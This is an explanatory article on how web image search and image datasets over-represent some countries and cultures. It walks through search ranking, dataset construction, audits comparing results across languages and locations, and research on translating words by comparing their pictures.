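# Geographic and cultural skew in image search and image datasets

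## How a word becomes a set of pictures

Geographic and cultural skew in images is the tendency of picture collections to show some places and ways of living much more than others. It appears in both web image search and datasets for training image models, because both draw on the same web pages. Geographic skew is a gap between a place's share of the images and a stated reference, such as its share of the world's people or houses. Cultural skew is a tendency to show one culture's version of a thing as the ordinary one, as when pictures for "wedding" show mostly white dresses.

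An image search for "house" might return mostly detached timber houses behind lawns, while a search for the Spanish word *casa* might return more plastered walls, tiled roofs and inner courtyards. This difference builds up in stages, some inside the search engine and some on the web it draws from, without anyone at the search company picking the images by hand.

### How image search finds pictures

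Image retrieval means finding pictures that match a query by their surrounding text, their visual content, or both. Web search engines began with the surrounding text and still rely on it. Google's guide for website owners, updated in August 2025, describes search in three stages. Automated programs first crawl the web, following links from known pages to new ones and downloading text, images and video. Google then analyses each page and stores the result in an index, a very large database. When someone enters a query, Google finds matching pages in the index and ranks them.

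Some pictures never reach the search results. Google's crawler cannot reach pages that require a login, and Google does not promise to index every page it processes. If someone shares a photograph of their house only in a private chat, it will never appear in the results, however typical the house is of its town.

The engine then has to work out what the remaining pictures show. Google determines the subject of an image from the content of the page, including captions and image titles, combined with computer vision. The filename gives "very light clues". The most important added description is the alt text, a short description that a site's author attaches for people who cannot see the image. This text is usually in the language of the page. A photograph of a house in Oaxaca on an American travel blog carries English words, so it is easier to find under "house" than under *casa*. Conversely,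 *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (Magno, Araújo and colleagues, 2016) points out that Google Mexico may return a picture from a site in Spain because the words match.

A search engine matches a query to its index partly by finding the same words. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* calls shared keywords the most basic sign of relevance. It also describes a synonym system that connects, for example, "change laptop brightness" with a page that has "adjust laptop brightness", and states that a search in French returns French-language results. The query language, the language a person searches in, therefore narrows the results a good deal before any ranking begins.

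Thousands of pictures may still match, and ranking decides which of them a person sees. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, updated in March 2025, lists the main ranking factors in rough order of importance: relevance, quality and credibility, user engagement, freshness, location and language, and page load time. The same factors generally apply to image results. Most have no obvious connection with geography, but they can still affect which places appear. Quality depends partly on which other sites link to a page, which helps sites that are already prominent. Engagement depends on what earlier users clicked. *Enhancing Image Quality in Microsoft Bing*, by Chen, Shen and Jaiman, describes a model Bing has used to score how attractive a picture is. With such a model, an estate agent's wide-angle shot may well rank above a snapshot of a more ordinary home.

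Localisation means adjusting results to the user's apparent country or region. Google says a search for "football" is likely to bring up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London. Microsoft considers the user's country and city, where the page is hosted, the page's language and where its other visitors are. Query language and location are separate inputs, so a person who types *casa* in Chicago may see different results from a person who types it in Madrid. A researcher who changes both at once cannot tell which one changed the pictures.

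Newer systems can also match pictures to a query without using any words on the page. A model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the picture, and turns the query into a list with the same number of entries. The model's makers train it so that similar items have similar lists. To compare two lists, engineers commonly use cosine similarity, which multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 because they point in the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0, which means unrelated. Real embeddings are much longer. *Turing Bletchley*, Microsoft's 2021 announcement of a model covering 94 languages, describes embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

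To test that model, Microsoft took 30 million random web images, removed their captions and other text, and retrieved pictures by embedding alone. A Korean query found the Eiffel Tower at night. In 2023 Microsoft reported that Bing's image search was using a slimmed-down version of a later model in the series to compare the query's embedding with those of the images. The embeddings of "Mount Fuji" and its Japanese name, 富士山, are close to each other and to those of photographs of the mountain.

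This should bring the results for "house" and *casa* closer together, since the two words should have nearly the same embedding. Whether the results also become more representative of the world's actual houses depends on which pictures the model learned from.

### How training collections are made

For years the standard way to build an image dataset was to use a search engine. ImageNet, the collection behind much of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s, began with WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms, one set per concept. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe sending each concept's synonyms to several search engines. A conference poster by the project, ImageNet (2009), lists these as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team added longer queries, such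 as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet". They also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the versions of WordNet in those languages.

The image searches returned more than 10,000 candidate images per concept on average, but only about 10% of image search results were accurate at the time. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each concept's definition and a link to Wikipedia, then voted on whether each picture showed the concept. Harder concepts needed more votes, so "Burmese cat" needed more than "cat". On the concepts the team checked, 99.7% of the labels were correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts by August 2014.

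The vote is a good check on whether a picture shows a house, but it doesn't check where the house is. The team wanted variety in appearance, position, viewpoint and background, and told workers to accept pictures with clutter or partly hidden objects. A set of 700 correctly labelled pictures could still pass if all the houses were in one country.

Translating the queries widens the pool, though how far is open to dispute. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2021) object in *Dataset Diversity* that all the added languages except Chinese are European. That is fair, although Spanish also reaches pages from Mexico to Argentina. The list of concepts also starts from English nouns, a limit that more languages would not remove. A type of dwelling that has a name in Hindi but no entry in WordNet gets no query in any language.

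The makers of other datasets used much the same method. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reports that the makers of PASCAL, COCO and Places, three widely used collections, fixed a list of concepts and then searched the internet for pictures of them. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) describes a smaller attempt in the style of ImageNet, also using translated queries.

The larger collections of recent years are built by scraping the web for images that come with text, rather than by starting from a list of nouns. Each image is kept with its caption, which is often the description on the page it came from. Microsoft trained the first Turing Bletchley model on billions of such pairs. One of its published examples is a restaurant menu captioned with the restaurant's name and "Evanston, IL, United States". Another has a Russian caption meaning "photo of jugs of water", in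 which the language is the only clue to the country. Many captions must be like this, because people who photograph their own house have little reason to mention the country.

Developers use these pairs to train contrastive image-text models, such as OpenAI's CLIP. The model computes an embedding for every image and every caption in a batch. Training then adjusts the model to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, and to lower the similarity between that image and the other captions in the batch. A batch of 1,000 pairs has 1,000 matches and 999,000 mismatches. Training doesn't include a definition of a house, so the embedding of "house" ends up near the embeddings of whatever photographs with "house" in their captions tend to show.

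The captions are mostly English, at least in the early models. *Bootstrapping a high quality multilingual multimodal dataset for Bletchley* notes that CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model from Google, concentrated on English because English data is easy to get from the web. Microsoft's 2021 model also had mainly English captions. To cover other languages, Microsoft added 500 million pairs of translated sentences and trained the model to give each sentence and its translation similar embeddings. The model can therefore connect *casa* to pictures largely through "house", so a Spanish speaker may get the kinds of pictures that English-language web pages label "house". Later training on captions in many languages should weaken this effect, but by how much would need to be measured.

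### Three causes of difference

When "house" and *casa* bring up different pictures, the translated word may cover different things. *Casa* can mean both "house" and "home", so a search for it can reasonably return a flat or a living room. Languages also divide up actions differently. Krell, Bernd and colleagues (2017), in *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data*, describe research by Choi and Bowerman on children who speak English and Korean. English separates putting something *in* from putting it *on*, while the Korean verbs *kkita* and *nehta* separate a tight fit from a loose one, so no pair of queries would match exactly the same pictures in both languages. Ambiguous words also cause problems. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete and "crane" a bird or a machine, and a translator has to choose. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* dealt with this by searching for "boxer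 dog" and "crane bird", adding the extra word before translation.

Even when a word is translated perfectly, the things it names look different from place to place. Builders, for example, use materials that are cheap nearby and suit the climate. A search engine that showed the same houses for Norway and Rajasthan would misrepresent at least one of them, so some difference between results is accurate.

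Each language also draws on pages from different places. Dutch-language pages come mostly from the Netherlands and Belgium, while English-language pages come from many countries and are often about countries where few people speak English. For example, Mandal and colleagues note that the query "Farmers in Thailand" returns images mainly from English-language websites. The photographs may be good, but foreign editors and travellers will have chosen many of them. People also photograph some places more than others. Krell and colleagues report that a collection of 99 million Flickr images leans towards the United States and, less strongly, Europe, and towards places such as tourist destinations.

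### The mixture formula

The last two causes combine in a way that simple arithmetic can describe. Take one type of scene, such as a timber house, and one query language. Then:

share of the scene among the results = sum over countries of (the country's share of pages in that language) × (the scene's share among that country's photos)

In symbols, P(s | L) = Σ w(c | L) × p(s | c), where s is the scene, L is the language and c runs over the countries. This is a weighted average of p across countries. The weights, w, depend on who publishes in the language, and p depends on what houses look like in each country's photographs.

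This example uses invented numbers and divides the world into North America and everywhere else. Timber houses appear in 60% of photographs of houses from North America and 10% of those from elsewhere. North America produces 80% of the pages in language A and 10% of the pages in language B.

| Invented example | From North America | From elsewhere | Timber houses in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.8 × 60% = 48% | 0.2 × 10% = 2% | 50% |
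| Language B | 0.1 × 60% = 6% | 0.9 × 10% = 9% | 15% |

In the example, one group of searchers sees timber in half the pictures and the other sees it in about one in seven, even though every photograph is genuine and every label is right. With only two regions, the gap between the languages is the difference in page shares times the difference in timber shares, which is 0.7 × 50 points, or 35 points. If either difference were zero, there would be no gap.

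Whether a result counts as skewed depends on what it is compared with. Suppose North America has 10% of the world's houses (also an invented figure). A fair sample of the world's houses would then show 15% timber. The results for language B match that share, while those for language A are 35 points above it. For a reader who wants to see houses in North America, language A gives the closer results, though they still fall short of the 60% timber share there.

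The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much ImageNet's translated queries could help. If half of a dataset's pictures came from queries in language A and half from queries in language B, 32.5% of them would show timber houses. That is closer to the global reference than 50%, but still more than twice the fair share.

The formula treats the results as a random draw from the matching photographs, but search engines do not draw at random. Localisation changes the weights. If an engine counted North American pages double for a searcher in Chicago, language B's share of timber houses would rise from 15% to about 19% for the same query. A preference for attractive pictures would also change the scene shares.

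The formula also doesn't cover differences in meaning, because it assumes that both words mean the same thing. Suppose language B's word also means "home", and half of its results are living rooms. Timber houses then fall from 15% of the pictures to 7.5%, even though the pages come from the same mix of countries. Someone who counted only timber houses could easily attribute that second drop to geography.

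## Comparing search results for the same word in different languages

Nobody outside a search company can see the weights in the mixture formula, so researchers who want to know how results differ between languages have to send queries and compare the results. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) did this in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for English nouns and their Hindi translations. For "wedding", they printed four photographs from the English search beside five from the Hindi search, and for "spices", four from each. The English and Hindi pictures are clearly different.

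Seventeen photographs can illustrate the effect but not measure it. DeVries and colleagues describe them as representative samples, but don't say how they chose them or give a count of what the other results showed. One of the Hindi "spices" pictures is credited to the University of Michigan, so a search in Hindi doesn't always lead to a photographer in India.

An audit is more systematic. The researcher fixes the queries and locations in advance, saves every result down to a chosen rank, and then counts some feature of the results. In audits of image search, researchers have mostly counted how many pictures two searches share, or who appears in them.

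### Counting repeated pictures

Magno and colleagues counted the pictures that search results had in common. They used Google Translate to translate the queries "woman", "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" into each country's official language. They then sent the queries to Google's service for 42 countries and Bing's service for 22, requesting 100 images each time. They discarded any image in which software did not find exactly one face, which left 11,314 images from Google and 5,824 from Bing.

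To count repeats, Magno and colleagues gave each image a fingerprint that could identify the same photograph on different websites. Web addresses don't work for this because two sites can host the same picture, and comparing the files fails if someone has resized one of them. To make the fingerprint, the software shrinks the picture to a grid 9 pixels wide and 8 high and turns it grey. It then compares each pixel with its neighbour to the right and records a 1 if the left one is brighter and a 0 if not. Each row of nine pixels gives eight comparisons, so the picture becomes a string of 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy should produce the same string, although a heavily cropped copy probably would not.

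They compared lists of fingerprints with the Jaccard index, which is the number of images in both lists divided by the number of different images across the two lists. If two lists of 100 images share 10, there are 190 different images, and the index is 10/190, or about 0.05. If they share half their images, the index is only 50/150, or about 0.33, so a Jaccard index tends to look lower than people expect.

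Google and Bing returned mostly different pictures. For the same query in the same country, the average similarity index was 0.04 for "woman", 0.06 for "beautiful woman" and 0.11 for "ugly woman". An index of 0.11 means that two lists of 100 pictures share only about 20. A finding about one search engine may therefore not hold for another.

Magno and colleagues found a much stronger pattern when they compared all 861 pairs of countries on Google. Countries with the same language formed clusters with many shared pictures, while countries with different languages shared almost none.

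This suggests that language matters more than location. The searches from Mexico and Spain used the same Spanish words and differed only in the country setting, and their results overlapped strongly. The searches from Mexico and the United States differed in both country and language, and the overlap disappeared, although the countries are neighbours. If location were the main cause, Mexico's results should have looked more like the United States' than Spain's. The argument is indirect, though, because Magno and colleagues never searched in two languages from one country.

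They also repeated the searches for the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking countries, this time accepting only images from sites under each country's web domain, such as .mx for Mexico. The clusters almost vanished, leaving only a few values below 0.1, between Mexico and Spain and among Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Some of this drop was inevitable, because no page is under both .mx and .es, so an image could count as shared only if sites in both countries had published it. The low scores still show that the earlier overlap came mainly from Google returning the same pages for different countries, rather than from websites in each country reusing the same photographs.

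Compared with ordinary searches, the local searches also showed a larger share of Black women for almost every query in Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia, and a smaller share for almost every query in Argentina and Australia, where most people are white. In Nigeria, ordinary results were therefore less representative of the country's people than results from Nigerian sites. This fits the mixture formula, since Nigerian sites are probably a small part of everything published in English. However, face-analysis software assigned the racial categories, so the exact shares are uncertain.

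### Separating language from location

Paramita, Orphanou and colleagues (2021) carried out the missing test, with one location and several languages, in *Do you see what I see?*. They asked 400 online workers in Britain, Germany, Spain and Italy to suggest image searches for a photo documentary about the Covid-19 pandemic. After removing poor responses, they ran the searches on Google in November 2020 in two ways.

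In the first experiment they kept the words the same and changed the location. They took 324 English queries from the British workers and sent each one with the location set to each of the four countries. On average, two countries shared 46% of their top 30 results, or about 14 pictures. (This measure divides the shared pictures by the length of one list. The Jaccard index for the same overlap would be about 0.30.)

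In the second experiment, the researchers kept the location set to Britain and changed the language. They used 50 sets of queries that meant the same thing in two or more languages, and took the wording from what workers in each country had typed to avoid unnatural translations. The average overlap in results was between 0% and 4%. The exceptions were queries that shared words, such as "home office during covid" and the German "homeoffice in covid", which had 40% of their results in common.

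Changing the language therefore made far more difference than changing the country. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different queries. Paramita and colleagues also matched web addresses rather than pictures, so the same press photograph on a British and a German news site would count as two images. They think such cases were rare.

Two lists can share no pictures and still show much the same things. To check this, Paramita and colleagues had software label each image with 20 general tags, such as "street" or "shopping", and compared the sets of tags. The Jaccard index for the tags was 0.63 when only the location changed and 0.35 to 0.40 when only the language changed. The content therefore differed more between languages than between locations, but much less than the near-zero overlap in pictures suggests. The tags are also crude, and would probably miss the difference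 between a hospital ward in Milan and one in Manchester.

The effect of location depended heavily on the search term. For "lockdown protest london", 94% of the pictures were the same wherever the search came from, compared with only 2% for "covid". "Covid" is the same word in all four languages, so Google could find plenty of local pages containing it in each country, and it favored those pages. Few German or Italian pages contained "lockdown baking", so 86% of the pictures for that search were the same.

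This makes the result from Magno and colleagues harder to explain. The Spanish word for "woman" appears on both Spanish and Mexican pages, so Google could have localised those searches too. Yet the results overlapped strongly. Google may have localised less in 2016, or the programming interface used in the study may have localised less than the ordinary website.

Paramita and colleagues also calculated a localisation rate, which is the share of results that come from websites based in the searcher's country.

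| Language of the query | Country of the search | Results from that country's sites |
|---|---|---|
| English | Britain | 42% |
| English | Germany | 16% |
| English | Spain | 17% |
| English | Italy | 11% |
| German | Germany | 79% |
| Spanish | Spain | 72% |
| Italian | Italy | 93% |
| German, Spanish or Italian | Britain | 8–10% |

These rates are about the best estimate an outsider can get of the country weights in the mixture formula, though they also reflect Google's ranking. Someone in Italy who searches in Italian gets results almost entirely from Italian websites. If the same person searches in English, only about one result in nine is Italian. Across the four countries, about a third of the results for English queries came from American sites. Even an English query about Italy may not return Italian sites, and the search "photos hospital wards pandemic italy" returned none.

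A website's country is not always the country shown in its pictures. When Paramita and colleagues searched for "london standstill during covid" from Germany, many results came from the German broadcaster DW and counted as local to Germany, although they presumably showed London. The rates for German, Spanish and Italian are also based on only 21 to 28 queries each, all about one unusual event.

A third setting, the browser's language, can also affect results. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) audited ordinary web results, not images, for queries that included the Israel–Palestine conflict. Automated searchers in different places received different results, and the differences grew, most of all on Google, when each browser used the main language of its location. Paramita and colleagues kept the interface in English throughout, so their first experiment may understate how much results differ for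 people who use Google in their own language.

### Measuring what the pictures show

Mandal and colleagues tried to measure how different the pictures themselves were. They divided the world into nine regions and paired each with a widely spoken language and one or two populous countries, for example Hindi for South Asia and Swahili for sub-Saharan Africa. For each region, they searched Google for five occupations: CEO, engineer, nurse, politician and school teacher. They collected 150 images per search, cropped out the faces with software, and picked 20 at random. This gave them 45 sets containing 900 faces in total.

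A recogniser trained on ImageNet then turned each face into an embedding. To compare two faces, Mandal and colleagues subtracted the cosine similarity from 1. They call the result an image similarity score, although a higher score means the faces are less alike. Identical images score 0 and unrelated ones score 1.

Faces from the same search had an average score of 0.9803, and faces from different regions averaged 0.9885. Mandal and colleagues conclude that varying the language and location makes a collection more diverse. The difference is in the direction they expected, but it is only 0.0082 on a scale from 0 to 2. In 15 of the 45 sets, the faces from a single search were more varied than the average for faces from different regions. For "engineer", the average was 0.9925 for faces from the same search and 0.9939 for faces from different regions.

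A bigger problem is that both averages are so close to 1. By this measure, two images of engineers from the same search are already almost unrelated, which leaves hardly any room to detect a difference between regions. The measure may mostly reflect things like pose and lighting.

The cropping removes much of the evidence too. Mandal and colleagues kept headwear and any visible clothing because these are part of a person's culture, but the face fills 80% of each picture, so classrooms, offices and streets are mostly gone. The researchers also changed the language and location together.

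Their last test is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They took two faces from each of the 45 sets to make a deliberately diverse collection of 90, which scored higher (0.9895) than four well-known face datasets. But Flickr-Faces-HQ, an ordinary dataset scraped from Flickr, scored 0.9940. Either searching in many languages isn't necessary for a diverse dataset, or the score is a poor measure of diversity. The second seems more likely, given how little the score varied.

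Counting people is cruder, but the results are easier to interpret. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google for "person" in the main language of each country. They chose the word because it has a single form even in languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, a man is also *una persona*. They used a virtual private network (VPN) to make each search appear to come from the country being studied, and research assistants who did not know the hypothesis counted the men and women in the first 100 results.

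The assistants covered 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 in November. In the second round, men made up about 90% of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. Vlasceanu and Amodio compared these shares with the Global Gender Gap Index, a yearly score for equality between men and women in work, education, health and politics. Countries with more inequality tended to have a higher share of men in their results. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries.

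Among the countries in both rounds, the correlation between the August and November shares was 0.60, so one country's share can change a good deal in three months, and Belgium's 30% deserves little weight on its own. Vlasceanu and Amodio also changed language and location together, though they found no significant difference in shares between languages with and without grammatical gender.

Other audits suggest that the pattern depends on the query. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) used professionally translated job titles to search in several countries' official languages, and found that the share of women in the results was similar across languages for some jobs. Pew suggested that results may be skewed because publishers often illustrate "chief executive" with a man, or because users click on those pictures more often. It could not test either explanation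 because the ranking systems are secret.

In *Invisible in Search?*, the most recent large audit of image results, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) searched Google for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 locations, mostly in Europe. They searched in official languages and sometimes a second common language, collected 4,381 results, and used software to identify the people and scenes in them.

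Every image from the Hebrew search in Israel included people, compared with fewer than 60% in Sweden and Croatia. Nearly all the Italian results showed victims in the setting of the atrocity, such as a camp or a deportation, while fewer than half of the Serbian and Hebrew results did. Women's share of the people shown varied little between countries and never reached 50%.

Makhortykh and colleagues expected national gender equality to predict the share of women, as it had for "person", but they found no meaningful link. The number of Holocaust memorials in a country did not predict how often the images showed people or atrocities. The sample was mostly European countries, which probably differ less from one another than countries worldwide do, and this may have made a link with gender equality harder to find. The software also counted anyone in the pictures, including politicians at memorial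 ceremonies. Still, the audit gives reason not to assume that search results mirror a country's society. They may depend more on which museums and newspapers publish in the language and which photographs those institutions use.

### Whether the results change what people think

Vlasceanu and Amodio also tested whether skewed results affect the people who see them. They recruited 130 people in the United States and chose four jobs that most Americans have never heard of, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Each participant first guessed whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, and most guessed a man. Participants then saw a mock page of Google image results for the job. Some pages showed nine men for every woman, like the results for "person" in Hungary or Turkey, and others showed equal numbers of men and women, like those in Iceland or Finland.

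When they guessed again, participants named a woman 58% of the time after the equal pages and 31% of the time after the pages full of men. When they then chose between a male and a female applicant for the job, they picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after the equal pages. In two further experiments, participants who saw pages with 70% women came to see the job as more female and chose to hire women more often.

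The experiments deliberately used unfamiliar jobs, so participants had little else to go on, and they answered right after seeing the pages. Someone who has been to twenty weddings is unlikely to change their idea of a wedding because of one page of results. But people often search for pictures of things they have never seen, such as a wedding in a country they know little about, which puts them in much the same position as the participants. The experiments did not include pictures of foreign places or customs, so this remains a guess.

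### What is known about "house" and "child"

No one seems to have systematically compared image search results for "house" or "child" in different languages, even though everyday words like these are the obvious examples of the problem. The closest search audits covered "woman" and "person". Their results suggest that Spanish and English searches for "child" would share few pictures, but don't show how the children, their clothes or their surroundings would differ.

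Writing about "child" is informal and in English. Bustle included "child" and "baby" in an article about bias in Google Images but did not compare languages. The Next Web (2017) looked at the related phrase "happy family" and traced three of the pictures to Getty Images, an agency that sells photographs to newspapers and advertisers. On Getty's own site, 87 of the first 100 results for the phrase showed white families, making them less diverse than Google's results. Much of the skew in such a search may therefore come from the photographs that agencies offer, before a search engine ranks them.

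The closest evidence for a broad range of ordinary words comes from translation research rather than from audits of search engines. *Cultural and Geographical Influences on Image Translatability of Words* measures how closely the images for a word resemble those for its translation.

A researcher could audit "house" without much difficulty by searching for "house" and *casa* from both Chicago and Madrid, which would give four lists of pictures. Comparing the two words within each city would show the effect of language, and comparing the two cities for each word would show the effect of location. The researcher would also need to repeat the searches, since results change from week to week. *Representativeness and face-ism* (Ulloa, Richter and colleagues, 2022) used similar controls in a study of gender, with four search engines, three locations, two browsers and two rounds of searches. Labelling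 the houses would be the slow part, because someone has to decide where each photograph was taken and what kind of building it shows.

### Relevance or bias

It is disputed whether any of this is a fault in search engines. Luo, Puett and Smith (2023), in *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant*, call it language bias. They say a platform has language bias if the language of the query leads to a systematically unrepresentative sample of the topics and views the platform holds. In their image search example, Google mostly shows white Western gowns for the English query "wedding dress", and rarely a Japanese bridal kimono or an Indian draped garment like a sari.

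They measured text results rather than images. They searched for "Buddhism" and related terms in 12 languages, with the location always set to the United States, and compared the titles of the top 50 results. No two languages had closely matching results. English searches led to meditation centres and educational sites, while Vietnamese ones led to Buddhist organisations that described their rituals. For "Dalai Lama", the biography on the Nobel Prize website was always among the top five results in English, French and German. It never appeared in the Chinese results, because the page has no Chinese version. Results for technical terms such as "Jacobian matrix" differed little between languages.

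One argument for showing different results in each language is that most people want local pictures. Someone in Ohio who types "wedding dress" is probably planning or attending a wedding there, and a page that represented all the world's weddings would be mostly useless to her. The same is true for a bride in Jaipur who searches in Hindi. Luo and colleagues accept that showing people the majority view of their own culture makes them more satisfied in the short term. They object that search companies profit from this satisfaction, while users come away believing that they have seen the whole range of what exists.

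Luo and colleagues judge the results against everything in the search engine's index, while their opponents judge them against what the particular searcher wants. Neither side compares them with the world itself. If Google drew its pictures of wedding dresses at random from its whole index, it would satisfy Luo and colleagues' definition, but the pictures would still over-represent the countries that publish the most. Luo and colleagues also don't try to measure the gap between the results and the index, which would be very difficult from outside the company.

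The case for relevance is strong when a language is spoken mainly in one country, as with Italian in Italy, where 93% of results were local. It is much weaker for languages spoken in many countries. A woman in Lagos who searches in English may want local pictures as much as the bride in Jaipur does, but the audit by Magno and colleagues suggests that she is less likely to get them. Paramita and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier audit by Ballatore, Graham and Sen, in which searches for capital cities in richer regions tended to return local websites, while searches for those in the Global South often returned pages from the Global North. Making results more relevant for these searchers would mean returning more local ones.

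Immigrants who search in their first language may miss local information. When someone in Britain searched for pictures of the pandemic in German, Spanish or Italian, only 8–10% of the results came from British sites, even though the searcher was subject to British rules. Paramita and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous in a health emergency.

Adding a country to the query is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't always give a fair picture of the place. Mandal and colleagues note that "Asian boy" returns mostly East Asian children, and that "Egypt" returns pyramids. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* found that Google's own image-checking software rated more than 40% of the pictures of women from Brazil and the Dominican Republic as likely to be "racy", compared with 4% for American women. Such software makes mistakes, but the gap is very wide. Adding a country also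 helps only people who already know there is something else to look for.

Relevance is therefore a good standard for shopping or planning a wedding, if the engine has correctly inferred which place the searcher cares about. The standard that Luo and colleagues propose suits a pupil who wants to know what weddings are like around the world, or an editor who needs pictures for an encyclopedia article. It also suits research that depends on sources in several languages. *CocoonBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that search the web, contains only questions that cannot be answered by searching in just one of the languages checked. In one case, Latvian results identify a Soviet labour camp, but finding the modern name of its administrative centre requires a further search in Russian.

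People who build training datasets have the least reason to accept local results. Mandal and colleagues call localisation a good technique for serving users, but say it can limit the diversity of a dataset. A page of white gowns suits a bride who wants one, but a recogniser that learns the word "wedding" from that page may later have to label photographs from Jaipur, where brides often wear other colours.

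## Translating words by comparing their pictures

In the search audits, searches in different languages had almost no photographs in common. Other research, which aimed to build dictionaries, measures how similar the photographs from different languages look for thousands of ordinary words. Translation software usually learns from existing translations, but many languages have few of these. Labelled photographs are easier to find. If the pictures for the Dutch word *fiets* look like the pictures for "bicycle", the two words probably mean the same thing.

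In *Learning Bilingual Lexicons Using the Visual Similarity of Labeled Web Images* (2011), Bergsma and Van Durme proposed translating words by comparing their pictures. They tested the method on words for physical objects in all 15 pairings of English, Spanish, Italian, French, German and Dutch.

### How the matching works

Suppose the software has to translate *fiets* and can choose from 500 English nouns. It collects search images for *fiets* and for every English noun, and turns each image into an embedding. It then takes the first *fiets* picture, measures its cosine similarity to every "bicycle" picture, and keeps only the highest value. It does the same for the other *fiets* pictures and averages the results. This example uses invented numbers and three pictures for each word:

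| | "Bicycle" 1 | "Bicycle" 2 | "Bicycle" 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fiets* 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| *Fiets* 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| *Fiets* 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The score is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 3, or 0.7. In symbols, AvgMax(f, e) = (1/n) Σ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, eⱼ), where the sum runs over the n pictures of the foreign word and j runs over the pictures of the English one. The software repeats this for "car", "chair" and the other nouns, and the noun with the highest score becomes the translation. Averaging all nine similarities would give only 0.51, because differences among the pictures of "bicycle" would lower the score.

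Bergsma and Van Durme described each image by its colours and small local patterns. With these features alone, the right translation came first for 31.1% of words. *Visual Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Transferred ConvNet Features* (Kiela, Vulić and Clark, 2015) instead used embeddings from a neural network trained on ImageNet, and the figure rose to 56.7%. A random guess among 500 words would be right 0.2% of the time.

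The list suited the method because its nouns often follow phrases like "photo of a". On a second list of 1,000 nouns, including words like the Spanish *desigualdad* (inequality), the right English word came first for 42% of Spanish nouns, 38% of Dutch ones and 28% of Italian ones. Kiela and colleagues point out that a search for an abstract word can still return pictures of something associated with it, such as voters for "democracy".

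### "Bicycle", "second" and "bold"

In *Limitations of Cross-Lingual Learning from Image Search*, Hartmann and Søgaard (2017) tested whether the method also works for verbs and adjectives. They took 557 English words from a standard research list, translated them into German, Danish, French, Russian and Italian with Yandex's translation service, and corrected the translations by hand. They then downloaded the first 50 images from Bing for each word in each language.

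The researchers worried that Bing might translate queries internally, which would make the pictures for two languages look more alike than they should. They therefore deleted identical images that appeared in both languages, and dropped any word pair with more than ten such images. This probably removed some easy matches, but it means the correct translations came from different photographs that looked alike.

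| Type of word | Right translation first | Right translation in the top ten | Average image dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns (375) | 49% | 67% | 0.75 |
| Adjectives (66) | 10% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Verbs (116) | 2% | 12% | 0.83 |

The last column measures how much the pictures for a single word differ from one another. Kiela, Hill and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Improving Multi-Modal Representations Using Image Dispersion*. To calculate it, take every possible pair of a word's images, score each pair as Mandal and colleagues scored faces (1 minus the cosine similarity, so identical pictures score 0), and average the results:

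d(w) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(iⱼ, iₖ))

Fifty images give 1,225 pairs.

"Bicycle" had the lowest dispersion of any English noun in the study, at 0.29, and its translation ranked first in all five languages. The English and German results were mostly plain pictures of a bicycle, like those in a shop's catalogue. "Second" had the highest dispersion, at 0.88. Some of its pictures were about coming second and others about the unit of time, while the pictures for the German *Sekunde* were mainly of clocks and sports scenes.

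Low dispersion doesn't guarantee a match, though. "Bold" had the lowest dispersion of the English adjectives because 95% of its pictures showed the BlackBerry Bold, a mobile phone. The German translation was *fett*, which is correct for bold type but more often means "fat", and 90% of the pictures for *fett* showed the *Star Wars* character Boba Fett.

Low dispersion can also be a sign of skew. If a search for "wedding" returned ceremonies from thirty countries, the word would have high dispersion and be hard to match. If the search returned nearly identical white dresses instead, dispersion would be low, and the word would be easy to match with its translation in any other language whose results had the same bias.

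Hartmann and Søgaard also tried embeddings made from text. These did better than the pictures in every comparison except English–Russian nouns, and they worked about equally well for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The text embeddings had an advantage because their makers had used a bilingual dictionary to build them. Still, their success with verbs suggests that verbs such as "create" are hard to translate from pictures mainly because they are hard to photograph.

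### The Massively Multilingual Image Dataset

In *Learning Translations via Images with a Massively Multilingual Image Dataset* (2018), Hewitt, Ippolito and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale. They started from existing dictionaries in which online workers had translated the most frequent Wikipedia words in 100 languages into English. They searched Google Images for each word in its own language, with matching language settings, and saved up to 100 images per word and the text of the pages they came from.

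Most of the languages have 8,000 to 10,000 words in the dataset, but the *Supplemental Materials* by Hewitt, Ippolito and colleagues list only 1,802 for Yoruba, 921 for Persian, 45 for Wolof and 30 for Kazakh.

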